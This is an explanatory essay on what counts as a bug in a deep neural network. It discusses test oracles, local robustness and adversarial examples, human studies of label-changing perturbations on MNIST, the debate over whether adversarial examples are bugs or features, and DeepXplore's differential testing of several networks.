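# What counts as a bug in a deep neural network

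## Why a trained network does not fit the ordinary definition of a bug

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "cat", by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the network's weights, which are the numbers that govern the arithmetic. Deep neural networks recognise speech, read medical scans and steer cars, and a branch of software engineering has developed to test them. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) surveyed 144 papers on testing machine learning systems. Of the publications they counted between 2007 and June 2019, 85% had appeared since 2016. Around 120 of the 144 papers dealt with supervised learning, which is training on examples that people have labelled with the right answer.

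The meaning of "bug" is settled enough for ordinary programs that few testers stop to define it. A bug is a mistake in the code that makes the program do something other than what its programmers wanted. Each part of that definition is hard to apply to a trained network.

### Fault, error and failure

ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, *Systems and software engineering* (2017), a reference dictionary for software engineers, distinguishes errors, faults and failures. An error is a human action that produces an incorrect result. A fault is the resulting flaw in the software, for instance an incorrect step or data definition. A failure is an externally observable event in which the system stops performing a required function, cannot perform it "within previously specified limits", or deviates from its specification. The dictionary lists "bug" as a synonym of fault, though in conversation people also use it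 for failures.

Suppose a shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but a programmer types "greater than 50" instead of "at least 50". The typing slip is the error, and the wrong comparison is the fault. A failure occurs each time a customer spends exactly £50 and is charged for delivery. This one fault could cause a thousand failures, or none if nobody ever spends exactly £50. ISO/IEC/IEEE warn that the numbers of faults and failures need not match, because testing can miss faults and one fault can cause failures that look different from each other. The shop's case is easy because changing one comparison stops all the failures, which confirms where the fault was.

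The vocabulary varies between standards and domains, as Khlaaf (2023) concedes in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, which urges AI developers to adopt the ISO/IEC/IEEE senses. "Error" causes the most confusion. In the dictionary, it can also mean the difference between a computed value and the true one, and machine learning researchers nearly always mean something like that. A network's "test error" is the share of test inputs that it gets wrong, and the term does not imply a human mistake. "Misprediction" is a safer word for a single output that differs from the input's label.

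### Specifications and oracles

Under this definition, a failure needs a specification, which is a statement of required behaviour that someone can check outputs against. It also needs what testers call an oracle, which is whatever determines whether an output is right, such as a rule, a label, a second program or a person. The term goes back to work by William Howden in 1978.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a partial function that takes a record of what the tester did and how the system responded, and returns true or false. "Partial" means that it may return nothing for some records. For a program that squares its input, the oracle accepts the output *o* for the input *i* exactly when *o* = *i*². The paper also defines an imaginary oracle, the ground truth *G*, which gives the right verdict on every record *a*. A real oracle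 *D* is sound if it never accepts wrong behaviour (*D*(*a*) ⇒ *G*(*a*)) and complete if it never rejects right behaviour (*G*(*a*) ⇒ *D*(*a*)). According to the paper, an oracle cannot in general be both.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a usable oracle. Elaine Weyuker's 1982 paper *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* is a classic statement of it. Weyuker considered a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it or if checking its output is too hard in practice. The clearest example is a program written to find an answer nobody has yet. Her partial remedy was the pseudo-oracle, a second program written separately to do the same job, so that a tester can compare the two programs' outputs.

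Barr and colleagues describe the problem more generally as telling desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. They sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by how each approached it. Of these, 317 used a formal specification, and 245 used some other artefact, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 relied on signs of trouble that need no specification, such as a crash. The remaining 56 dealt with the case where no automatic oracle exists and a person has to check the output.

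Ordinary software is often less tidy than the shop example, and Barr and colleagues remark that practitioners do not often write specifications. Missing specifications are therefore not unique to networks, but networks still seem to pose a further problem. A programmer with no written specification still had an intention when writing each line, and a colleague who reads the comparison with 50 can ask what it was. Ordinary programs also crash, which nearly everyone counts as wrong. A network that reads a 4 as a 9 does not crash, and no line of its code records anyone's intention about 4s.

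### Where a classifier's behaviour comes from

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. To build one for handwritten digits, developers collect images, and people label each image from 0 to 9. The developers choose an architecture (how many layers, and how they connect) and write a learning program, usually with a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. The learning program typically starts the weights at random values. It runs a batch of images through the network, computes a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce that number. It repeats this for many thousands of batches.

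Zhang and colleagues formally describe the aim of training as finding a model *h* that resembles the true concept *C*, which maps inputs to labels, "with a very small generalisation error". This error is the expected rate at which *h* and *C* disagree over all valid data, including data that nobody has collected.

People can recognise a 4 at a glance but cannot describe how they do it precisely enough to program it, so they train a network instead of writing a rule. Zhang and colleagues call machine learning a "particularly pernicious instance" of the oracle problem because, they say, such systems answer questions for which no previous answer exists. That is true of a forecast of next year's prices. It is not quite true of a digit, since any literate person can supply the answer for one image at a time, though no one can state a rule that covers all images. *Test Adequacy & Input Generation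 for DNNs*, a set of lecture slides by Yoo, points out that developers often use these models to replace people, and then need people's expensive judgement to test them.

Training is also meant to make a network's generalisation error small, so nobody expects a perfect score. A sorting routine that misorders one list in fifty is broken, but a digit classifier that misreads one image in fifty may be about as accurate as its training data and architecture allow.

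When the classifier misreads a 4, there is also usually no faulty line in the code that runs it. The code has multiplied and added correctly. The wrong answer comes from the weights, and no single weight is a step that somebody got wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe low accuracy as typically a combined effect of the training data, the learning program and the framework, with errors growing or shrinking as they pass from one to the next. Each of the three can contain an ordinary fault, such as a batch of images labelled with the wrong digit or a wrong sign in the learning program. If a tester finds such a fault, the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition applies to it, but the misread 4 alone does not show that one exists.

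Yoo's list of possible faults mixes defects with inputs. Defects in the framework, defects in the user's own code, and bad or biased training are all faults in the dictionary's sense. But the list also includes malicious inputs, and innocent inputs that the network gets wrong. The network fails on these inputs, but the inputs are not defects in the network. Yoo seems well aware of this, since he asks in the same slides whether an undesirable decision is "the input's fault, or the model's".

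Some researchers do look for the equivalent of a faulty line. In ordinary debugging, spectrum-based fault localisation ranks a program's statements by comparing which ones run in failing tests and which in passing ones. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) applies this idea to networks, ranking whole pathways of neurons by how suspicious they are. An earlier method, DeepFault, ranked single neurons. Such a ranking may well help with repairs, but someone must first decide what counts as a failing test. A suspicious pathway is also only statistically associated with those failures, and is not a place where someone made a mistake.

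### Two hundred wrong answers

We can compare definitions of a bug by asking how many bugs the same network has under each one. Suppose a digit classifier is tested on 10,000 labelled images that it was not trained on, and it gets 9,800 right and 200 wrong.

Zhang and colleagues define an ML bug broadly, as "any imperfection in a machine learning item" that causes a mismatch between existing and required conditions. The item may be the data, the learning program or the framework. The required conditions may concern correctness, robustness or privacy, and their survey also discusses fairness, efficiency and interpretability. This definition is close to the dictionary's definition of a fault, but it also covers faults in data.

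The definition cannot be used to count bugs in the invented classifier until someone specifies the required conditions. If the requirement is 95% accuracy, the classifier meets it, and its 200 wrong answers are no evidence of a bug. If the requirement is 99%, there is a discordance, and so presumably some imperfection, but the definition doesn't help to find it or to tell whether there are several. If the requirement is a right answer for every image, there are 200 discordances, caused by an unknown number of imperfections. The survey had good reason to leave the requirement open, since no single one could suit 144 papers on subjects as different as translation and self-driving cars. The workflow that Zhang and colleagues recommend begins with an analysis of what users expect, but a research test set usually consists of images and labels without such an analysis, and people disagree about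 who should supply it.

The survey also uses "bug" inconsistently. Just before the formal definition, Zhang and colleagues say they use the word for differences between existing and required behaviour, which are failures. The formal definition then applies it to the imperfection that causes those differences, which is a fault. This inconsistency would be harmless for the shop's delivery charge, because anyone who has seen the failure will soon find the comparison that caused it. With the classifier, it may not be possible to trace the failure to a fault in this way.

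When no requirement is stated, the default definition of failure is misprediction. The network *h* fails on an input *x* with label *y* when *h*(*x*) ≠ *y*. By this definition, the classifier fails on 200 of the 10,000 images. A computer can check this quickly, and two teams with the same labels will get the same count. The labels are a partial oracle in Barr and colleagues' sense, because they can be used to check predictions only for those 10,000 images.

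A network that misreads 200 images does not necessarily have 200 faults, or even one. Hashemifar and colleagues call misclassifications failure cases, but say they do not necessarily imply a bug, because no network can guarantee complete accuracy. A single misread image is not enough to identify the cause, which might be a wrong label, a scrawl on which people would disagree, or a clear but unusual digit that almost any classifier trained on the same images would miss. It might also be a real fault, such as a learning program that silently discarded half of the 7s.

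Repair does not settle whether the network has a bug, although it settled the question for the shop. Further training on the misread image will probably correct the answer. But the network uses the same weights for every image, so other answers can change too, and the correction does not show what was wrong before, if anything was. A good result does not rule out a bug either, because a fault in the learning program might reduce accuracy so little that 9,800 out of 10,000 looks good and nobody investigates. One could even argue from the dictionary's phrase about specified limits that a single misprediction is not a failure when the limit is a rate.

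Hashemifar and colleagues distinguish misclassifications from faults, but the distinction is hard to keep to. They report their results as a "fault detection rate" of 96.75% for their best variant, against 89.90% for DeepFault. Part of their evaluation generates adversarial inputs, which are inputs changed slightly, on purpose, so that the network's answer changes although a person's would not. If a misclassification need not reveal a fault, it is not obvious what a percentage of detected faults measures.

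### Why testing research needs an answer

Three lines of research depend on having some definition of a failure, each for a reason of its own.

Robustness testing makes small changes to an input and checks that the answer stays the same. In Yoo's notation, if *M* is the model, *i* an input and *f* an acceptable change, such as a slight darkening or rotation, then *M*(*f*(*i*)) should equal *M*(*i*). Testers write programs that search for chains of changes that break this equality. The search needs a definition of failure, and that definition depends on which changes are acceptable. A 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, and a classifier that still answers 6 is then wrong. Yoo thinks that only people can judge whether the outcome of a chain of changes is still acceptable, and that no clear line separates a lack of robustness from something more serious.

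A test adequacy criterion measures whether a set of tests is thorough enough. A familiar one for ordinary code is statement coverage, the percentage of a program's executable statements that the tests run. It is justified because a test cannot expose a faulty statement without running it. Yoo asks what the corresponding necessary condition would be for a network. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test activates above a threshold. To learn whether a substitute works, they must check whether test sets with higher scores find more faults, which requires a way to count faults. If they count mispredictions, they learn whether the criterion predicts mispredictions, but not whether it predicts faults.

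Test input generators are programs that make new inputs intended to cause failures. Collecting images, sounds or road scenes from the real world is slow, so a generator may alter an existing labelled input (a seed), draw a digit from adjustable curves, or use an image-producing model. Test lists for a sorting routine need no labels, because one specification covers every list, but a newly made image of a digit comes without a label. The tester can copy the seed's label and hope that it still fits, or pay people to judge the image. Either way, each reported failure depends on a claim about the right answer for that input.

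Researchers know about this problem. Paolo Tonella, a professor of software engineering in Lugano, devoted a keynote to it at the ICST software testing conference in April 2022, titled *Misconceptions in deep learning testing*. Tonella (2022) asked what a bug is, what a valid test input is, what a unique failure is, and when one can say that a test has detected a fault. He also asked whether deep learning components are deterministic, which affects the other questions because two training runs of the same program can produce networks that fail on different inputs. In his view, the choice of definition has "major implications" for what researchers can conclude about the effectiveness of new testing techniques. One keynote does not show how many researchers share this view, though Yoo's slides for students include the same question, "What is a bug?"

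The invented classifier shows how such an implication could arise. Suppose two generators each run for an hour against it. One produces 150 misread images, all of them 7s with a bar through the stem. The other produces 40, spread over every digit and many styles of handwriting. The first generator found nearly four times as many mispredictions, but they may all reflect a single problem.

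## 2013 to 2020: A failure as a changed answer to a barely changed input

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and co-authors found that they could make an accurate image classifier change its answer by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. They named the altered images adversarial examples. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) summarises their other findings. A standard optimisation method reliably found such images. The same altered image often fooled several networks, even ones with different architectures or training images. Much simpler classifiers, without the many layers of a deep network, had the same weakness.

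Whereas training changes a network's weights to bring its output closer to the label, an attacker searching for an adversarial example keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to push the output away from the label. The fast gradient sign method, which the 2014 paper introduced, does this in a single step. It calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts the pixel by a small fixed amount in that direction.

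A tester with one photograph labelled "panda" can make thousands of near-copies without paying anyone to label them, since a change too small to see presumably doesn't alter what the photograph shows. If the network answers "panda" for the original and "gibbon" for a near-copy, at least one answer must be wrong, and the tester can know this without a written specification of pandas. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 202 papers and remarked that all the testing approaches among them relate to this idea.

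### Local robustness

The formal version is called local robustness. A network *h* is locally robust at an input *x* if

*h*(*x*′) = *h*(*x*) for every *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ₚ ≤ *d*.

Here *x* is the original image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and *x*′ is any altered copy. The double bars stand for the distance between the two. The radius *d* is the largest distance the tester allows, and *p* determines how distance is measured. With *p* = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel, so a radius of 0.3 lets every pixel change at once by up to 0.3. With *p* = 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With *p* = 0, it is the number of changed pixels, however much each one changes.

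The formula contains no label. A network that answered "3" for every image would be locally robust everywhere, so robustness means little without accuracy. Huang and colleagues' definition of an adversarial example deals with this by starting from an image *x* that the network and a person classify alike. If *H* is the person's answer, an altered image *x*′ is adversarial when

*H*(*x*′) = *H*(*x*), ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ₚ ≤ *d*, and *h*(*x*′) ≠ *h*(*x*).

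A computer can check the last two conditions, but the first requires a person to look at every altered image, which is the work testers wanted to avoid. Testers instead approximate the person's judgement by treating two images within a very small distance of each other as the same, as Huang and colleagues explain using a picture of a traffic light. The first condition then becomes an assumption that the true label is constant within that distance of the original image.

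### The concolic oracle

In *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) built this assumption into an automatic testing tool called DeepConcolic. Concolic testing alternates between running a program on actual ("concrete") inputs and solving equations about its behaviour ("symbolic" analysis). DeepConcolic can start from a single seed image. It looks for a neuron that no test has activated and picks the existing test that comes closest to activating it. It then solves for a new image that activates the neuron while staying as near as possible to the old one. It repeats this until it has met every coverage target it can, then checks the collected images for failures.

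Two definitions in the paper determine which images count. Let *O* be a set of inputs whose correct classification is known, such as the training images. Under Definition 11, a new input *t*′ is a valid test if *O* contains some *t* with ‖*t* − *t*′‖ ≤ *b*, where *b* is a distance that the tester chooses. "Valid" therefore means close to a labelled image, and nobody has to confirm that *t*′ still looks like a digit.

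Definition 12 is the oracle. Write *O*(*t*′) for the member of *O* nearest to *t*′. The test passes if

argmaxⱼ *v*[*t*′]ₖ,ⱼ = argmaxⱼ *v*[*O*(*t*′)]ₖ,ⱼ,

where *v*[*t*′]ₖ,ⱼ is the number that the network's last layer, *K*, produces for category *j*, and argmax picks the category with the largest number. In words, the network must give the new image the same answer that it gives to the nearest labelled image.

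Both sides of that equation are the network's own answers. Suppose the network classifies a labelled 4 as a 9. A near-copy that it also classifies as a 9 passes, though wrong, and a near-copy that it correctly classifies as a 4 fails. This will not matter much for a classifier that is right on 98% of its seeds, but it would matter for a weak one. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, the test oracle for local robustness, as printed, checks only whether each test lies close to a correctly labelled input and does not use the network's answer at all. That is a check on validity in the sense of Definition 11, so the formula is presumably incomplete.

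Sun and colleagues ran DeepConcolic on networks for two standard image collections, MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten categories). They accepted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, or up to 100 changed pixels. When the tool targeted neuron coverage, 13.93% of the MNIST tests were adversarial under the per-pixel measure and 0.53% under the pixel count. On CIFAR-10 the pixel count gave the higher rate, 5.59% against 0.79%. Sun and colleagues call the effect of the distance measure remarkable, and say that the field has not settled on a best one. Part of the difference may come from the tool, which searches differently under each measure. Some of the failures needed only the smallest possible change, either one pixel or one step of brightness out of 255. It is hard to argue that changes this small turned the digit into a different one.

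In the same year, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, listed bug finding among the aims of their experiments and added: "Bugs here refer to adversarial examples." In the abstract, they more cautiously called adversarial examples a proxy for bugs. They used the cautious wording in both places when they published the work in 2019 as *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*. That wording is better because it allows for bugs that adversarial examples do not reveal. But in 2021 Wang, Chen and colleagues still equated the two, writing in *RobOT* of "adversarial examples (a.k.a. bugs)".

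### Fifteen hundred new failures

The invented digit classifier from the previous section got 9,800 of its 10,000 test images right. Suppose a tester attacks each of those 9,800 and, for 1,500 of them, finds an altered copy within the radius that changes the answer. Under this definition, the classifier has 1,500 failures that its 98% test accuracy did not show, and the developers would probably want to know about them.

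The 1,500 is a count of seeds. Each seed may have an enormous number of failing copies, so a count of altered images would mostly measure how long the tester ran the program. A common summary, the robust error, is the share of inputs for which at least one change within the radius, including no change at all, produces a wrong answer. This includes the 200 images that the classifier already misclassified, so its robust error is at least 1,700 out of 10,000, or 17%.

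"At least" is needed because a better attack might find failures among the remaining 8,300 images. A mathematical proof could rule that out, but Huang and colleagues report that such proofs work only for small networks or give approximate bounds. Wang and colleagues include the attack in their definition of "empirical robustness", which is a network's accuracy on the adversarial examples that a named attack produces from a chosen set of images. Two teams can then compare results if they use the same attack, radius and distance.

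Like the 200 mispredictions, the 1,500 failures do not show how many faults caused them. But if the same altered images also cause errors in other teams' networks, a mistake in one team's training program is an unlikely explanation. Wang and colleagues note that a test that reveals a bug in ordinary code is useful because a programmer can patch the bug, whereas a test that reveals an adversarial example is useful only if retraining on it improves the network. They complain that most earlier testing research had not examined whether it does.

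### When the true label changes inside the radius

The oracle depends on the constant-label assumption, which is false if a small change to an image turns a 3 into a 5. The oracle then reports a failure when the network correctly answers "5" and a pass when it wrongly answers "3". In Barr and colleagues' terms, the oracle is then neither complete nor sound.

Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and co-authors drew attention to the second kind of mistake in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019). They built a classifier that could also run backwards, reconstructing an image from the numbers inside the network. They then combined the numbers that determine the answer for one image with the remaining numbers from another. The reconstructed picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same output as the first, so it was ignoring most of what a person would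 use to tell the two apart.

Jacobsen and co-authors put no limit on the size of the change, which makes their result hard to apply to a test that only allows changes within a set radius. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, including Jacobsen, added a limit in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They asked whether changes within the radii that researchers used could alter the true label of an MNIST digit.

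Tramèr and colleagues used a program that took a test image, such as an 8, and searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It moved the 8 towards that image as far as the distance limit allowed. The version that counts changed pixels grouped the differences into clusters and tried to use as few clusters as possible. The program made 100 altered images for each distance setting. One member of the team also made 50 by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The team counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the judges agreed on a new one.

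| Change to the image | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | not applicable |
| A limited number of pixels | 55% | not reported |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |

The 55 successful changes under the pixel count altered about 26 pixels on average. This casts doubt on the limits used in the concolic experiments, which accepted up to 100 changed pixels, or a change of up to 0.3 per pixel, on the same digits. A limit of 0.3 per pixel clearly doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same on MNIST. This doesn't show that the failures DeepConcolic reported were false, because Tramèr and colleagues, unlike DeepConcolic, deliberately searched for changes that would alter the label. Later studies used human judges to measure how often ordinary test generators alter labels by accident.

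Networks were then tested on the images whose labels had changed. When the changes were measured by pixel count, an ordinary network agreed with the judges on 80% of the images, while five networks designed or trained to resist adversarial examples agreed on between 27% and 58%. With changes of 0.3 per pixel, the ordinary network agreed on 33%, and a network trained to withstand changes of that size agreed on none. This last comparison used only about twenty images, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the ordinary network also did better than every robust one at 0.4.

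One of the networks came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. On the 100 images that the program had altered within that limit, the network matched the original label 96% of the time and the judges' label only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with the judges 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the answer stays the same, which is wrong for many of these images.

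Tramèr and colleagues define *ε*\*(*x*) as the size of the smallest change that turns *x* into a different class. A network that gives the same answer everywhere within a radius larger than *ε*\*(*x*) must make some mistakes. Shrinking the radius below *ε*\*(*x*) avoids those mistakes for that image, but leaves out all the larger changes that a person would ignore, such as a faint grey wash over the whole background. A measure of distance that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would help. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as classifying perfectly, since one could then label any new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

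*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yao-Yuan Yang et al., 2020) offers a more optimistic argument. It measured the distance between differently labelled images in several standard datasets and found gaps well over twice the usual test radius. If every two differently labelled images are more than 2*r* apart, the zones of radius *r* around them cannot overlap, so some classifier can label every image correctly and give the same answer throughout each zone. A tester might conclude that any radius below half the gap is safe.

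For MNIST, Yang and co-authors put the smallest gap between training images at about 0.74 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues changed the labels that judges gave to a fifth of their images at 0.3, which is less than half that gap (0.37). Both results can hold because the gap is measured only between images in the collection, whereas the constant-label assumption covers every possible image inside the radius. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly pure black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinite supply of them might not include the altered images that their judges relabelled. The gap therefore shows that the demands on the network are consistent with one another, but not that a person would agree with them.

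All the human evidence here comes from MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was the only image collection for which anyone had trained networks to withstand changes this large. Tests on photographs generally use much smaller radii, where the assumption is probably safer, but it can still fail if the radius grows. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph in which a pineapple has replaced a goldfinch. Random noise of the same total size is barely visible in that photograph. Any picture with a small object has this problem, because covering the object changes few pixels.

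### Rotation, rain and fog

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of natural changes. Shifting a photograph sideways by two pixels hardly affects what a person sees, but it can change the value of nearly every pixel near an edge. The shifted image may therefore lie far outside the radius that a local robustness test covers, even though a slightly misaligned camera could easily produce it.

Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, replaced the radius with a range of such changes. They rotated each image by up to 30 degrees either way and shifted it by up to three pixels horizontally and vertically. They called the resulting images its "neighbours" and tested only a sample, since there are infinitely many. An image's "neighbour accuracy" is the share of the image and its sampled neighbours that the network classifies correctly.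 If the network correctly classifies an image and four of its five neighbours, the image's neighbour accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. In their main evaluation, they called an image "weak" if its neighbour accuracy was below 75%.

This turns a yes-or-no property into a matter of degree, which seems closer to how people think about reliability. In the study, the network labelled one photograph of a bird as an airplane, a cat and a dog at three different angles, but recognised another bird at every angle. Across nine combinations of network and image collection, Zhong and colleagues found that the weaker an image was, the more varied the wrong answers to its neighbours tended to be. They used this to flag weak images without knowing the right answer, by checking whether the network's answers to the neighbours disagreed.

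Zhong and colleagues still make the constant-label assumption, saying that it is standard in the literature to give a rotated image the label of the original. With a limit of 30 degrees that looks reasonable, even for a 6 or a 9. Networks that steer cars have no label to preserve, so Zhong and colleagues added rain or fog to road images and accepted the network's new steering angle if it fell within a threshold of the original that, like the rotation limit, somebody has to choose.

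Zhong and colleagues compare their method to bug localisation, but it searches the inputs instead of the program. Users can use the resulting list of weak images to decide which predictions to distrust. The comparison with finding a faulty line is limited, though, because the list does not show developers what to repair.

### Bugs or features

Researchers have disagreed about whether adversarial examples point to a fault, even when the true label plainly stays the same. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and co-authors, states one side in its title. It defines a feature as any quantity *f*(*x*) that can be calculated from an image *x*. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, so that the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robustly useful if this average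 stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Some features are useful but not robust, because they help predict the label on ordinary images but a tiny change reverses them. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using such features, even if people cannot see them.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10. They took each training photograph, say of a dog, and chose a new class at random, say "cat". They altered the photograph slightly until a trained network answered "cat", then stored it with that label. To a person, the results looked like ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels. They trained a new network on these photographs alone, and it classified about 63% of unaltered test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, they moved every class to the next one in a fixed order, so that the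 visible content of each photograph consistently pointed to a wrong answer. The new network still got about 44%. The alterations must have carried information that helps tell cats from dogs. This would also explain why one altered image fools many networks, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar features.

The journal *Distill* published several replies later that year. In *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others, and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. The new network learned almost nothing that worked on ordinary photographs, so the alterations apparently exploited quirks of a single network. Eric Wallace argued that the new network might partly be copying the old one, whose answers had supplied the labels, and showed that networks can learn a surprising amount from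 another network's ordinary errors. Ilyas and co-authors answered that they had never claimed that every adversarial example comes from a useful feature. That seems right, although the title of their paper is stronger than what they claimed.

Theory also suggests that adversarial examples have causes besides learned features. Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham proved in 2020 that many networks with random weights have adversarial examples close to most inputs. These networks have not learned any features from data, so their adversarial examples must have another cause, such as many small changes adding up across thousands of pixels. The question was still unsettled in February 2026, when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* described earlier work on causes as "some attempts to explain the phenomenon".

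Tramèr and colleagues found a feature in MNIST that, unlike those described by Ilyas and co-authors, survives small changes to the input. The number of bright pixels is a fairly good guide to whether an MNIST digit is an 8, even after a change of 0.4 per pixel, though no person would define an 8 that way. A network could use this feature to be accurate and robust on MNIST while failing to recognise an 8 in thin handwriting, and its stable answers would improve its score on a test of local robustness.

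For a tester, the dispute is mostly about faults. When a network labels a barely altered picture of a dog as a cat, the answer is wrong whatever caused it, and anyone who requires the network to agree with people will count it as a failure. The evidence from Ilyas and co-authors helps a tester decide where to look for the cause. If the network relied on a feature that really does predict the label, then the training program did what its developers asked, and the nearest thing to a fault is that they asked only for accuracy. If the altered image exploits a quirk of one network, as in Nakkiran's experiment, it makes more sense to look for something wrong with that network. A tester can't tell which kind an adversarial example is from the image alone, but testing it on several independently trained networks would give some indication.

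## 2017 to 2022: A failure as a disagreement between models or a broken rule

A test limited to invisible changes cannot show how a network behaves when the light fades or dirt covers part of a camera lens. In 2017, two overlapping teams proposed oracles for larger changes, meaning ways to decide whether a network's output is wrong. One oracle compares the outputs of several networks, and the other checks a single network against a rule about how its output should respond to a change.

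### DeepXplore

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) used differential testing, in which a tester gives the same input to several programs written for the same job and looks for differences in their outputs. This is Weyuker's pseudo-oracle applied on a large scale, and engineers had already used it to test C compilers and PDF viewers. It suits neural networks because many teams train their own networks for the same task.

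DeepXplore starts from a seed that all the networks put in the same class, *c*. The seed needs no label. The program picks one network at random, *F*ⱼ, and tries to change the seed so that *F*ⱼ abandons the answer *c* while the other networks keep it. To do this, it searches for an input *x* that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

Σₖ≠ⱼ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − *λ*₁ · *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + *λ*₂ · *f*ₙ(*x*).

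*F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* gives to class *c*. The sum therefore rewards inputs that the other networks still put in class *c*, and the second term penalises inputs that *F*ⱼ still puts there. The third term, *f*ₙ(*x*), is the output of a neuron *n* that no test has activated yet. The program includes this term to raise neuron coverage. The tester sets *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, the weights of the second and third terms.

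The program then calculates how brightening or darkening each pixel would affect this quantity, much as the fast gradient sign method does for a network's error. It adjusts the planned changes to fit a constraint that keeps the input realistic. The lighting constraint makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount. Another confines the changes to one small rectangle, as if something were blocking the camera, and a third adds tiny dark patches that imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, the program may add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components but may not delete any, so that the app keeps working. The program changes the input one step at a time, checking the networks' answers after each step, until *F*ⱼ disagrees with the others.

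Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five collections: handwritten digits, general photographs, road images, PDF files and Android apps. Using 2,000 seed inputs from each collection, they found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network. The three networks for handwritten digits had 827, 1,073 and 1,968. The program took about a second on a laptop, on average, to find each disagreement. In one case, a steering network correctly turned left for a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, for a slightly darker copy.

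Pei and colleagues call these inputs erroneous behaviours, but they warn against judging a set of test images by its size. Anyone with one such image can make many more by altering it slightly, and the errors may all have the same root cause.

### What a disagreement proves

DeepXplore defines a failure as an input on which networks trained for the same task give different answers. If only one answer can be right, at least one of them must be wrong, as with the panda and its near-copy. But this definition misses any mistake that all the networks share, and a disagreement alone does not show which network is wrong.

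Suppose another team trains a second digit classifier, and each classifier misreads 200 of the same 10,000 test images. They give the same wrong answer on 120 images. On the remaining 80 that each one misreads, the other is right, so the two disagree on 160 images. Comparing them finds 80 of the first classifier's 200 errors and misses the other 120. If the first team blamed its own classifier for all 160 disagreements, it would be wrong in 80 cases. Someone would have to check the 160 images to see which classifier was right, but that is much less work than labelling 10,000.

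In Barr and colleagues' terms, this oracle is neither sound nor complete for the first classifier. It accepts 120 wrong answers, and it rejects 80 right ones because the second classifier got them wrong.

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses mistakes that networks share, but they consider this a minor problem because teams mostly build and train their networks independently. If the two invented classifiers each erred independently on 2% of the images, we would expect both to be wrong on about four images, not 120. However, independent teams often train on the same public datasets, and a badly scrawled digit is hard for any classifier. Adversarial examples also often fool more than one network. Shared mistakes are therefore probably much more common than independence would imply, although the DeepXplore experiments did not measure how common.

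The number of failures also depends on which networks the tester compares. Pei and colleagues trained variants of one digit classifier and measured how long DeepXplore took to find a disagreement between each variant and the original. It found none within 1,000 steps when the training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, but took only about 257 steps on average when they differed by 10,000 images. A tester could therefore find hardly any failures in a poor network by comparing it with a nearly identical one, but many by comparing it with a better one.

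With three networks, a majority vote can suggest which one is wrong. Pei and colleagues used such votes to label 100 new digit images and added them to the training data. Accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than it did with the same number of randomly chosen or adversarial images, so the votes were presumably right often enough to be useful. But if two of the three networks make the same mistake, the majority label will be wrong, and training the third network on it will teach that network the mistake.

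The seed image can also help identify which network is wrong. Accurate networks that agree on a photograph are usually right about it, and a darker copy presumably shows the same thing, so the network that changes its prediction is probably the wrong one. This reasoning again relies on the constant-label assumption, applied to a change in lighting instead of a small pixel distance. DeepXplore needs no labels to find a disagreement, but deciding which network is wrong requires either a vote or an assumption about what the changed image shows.

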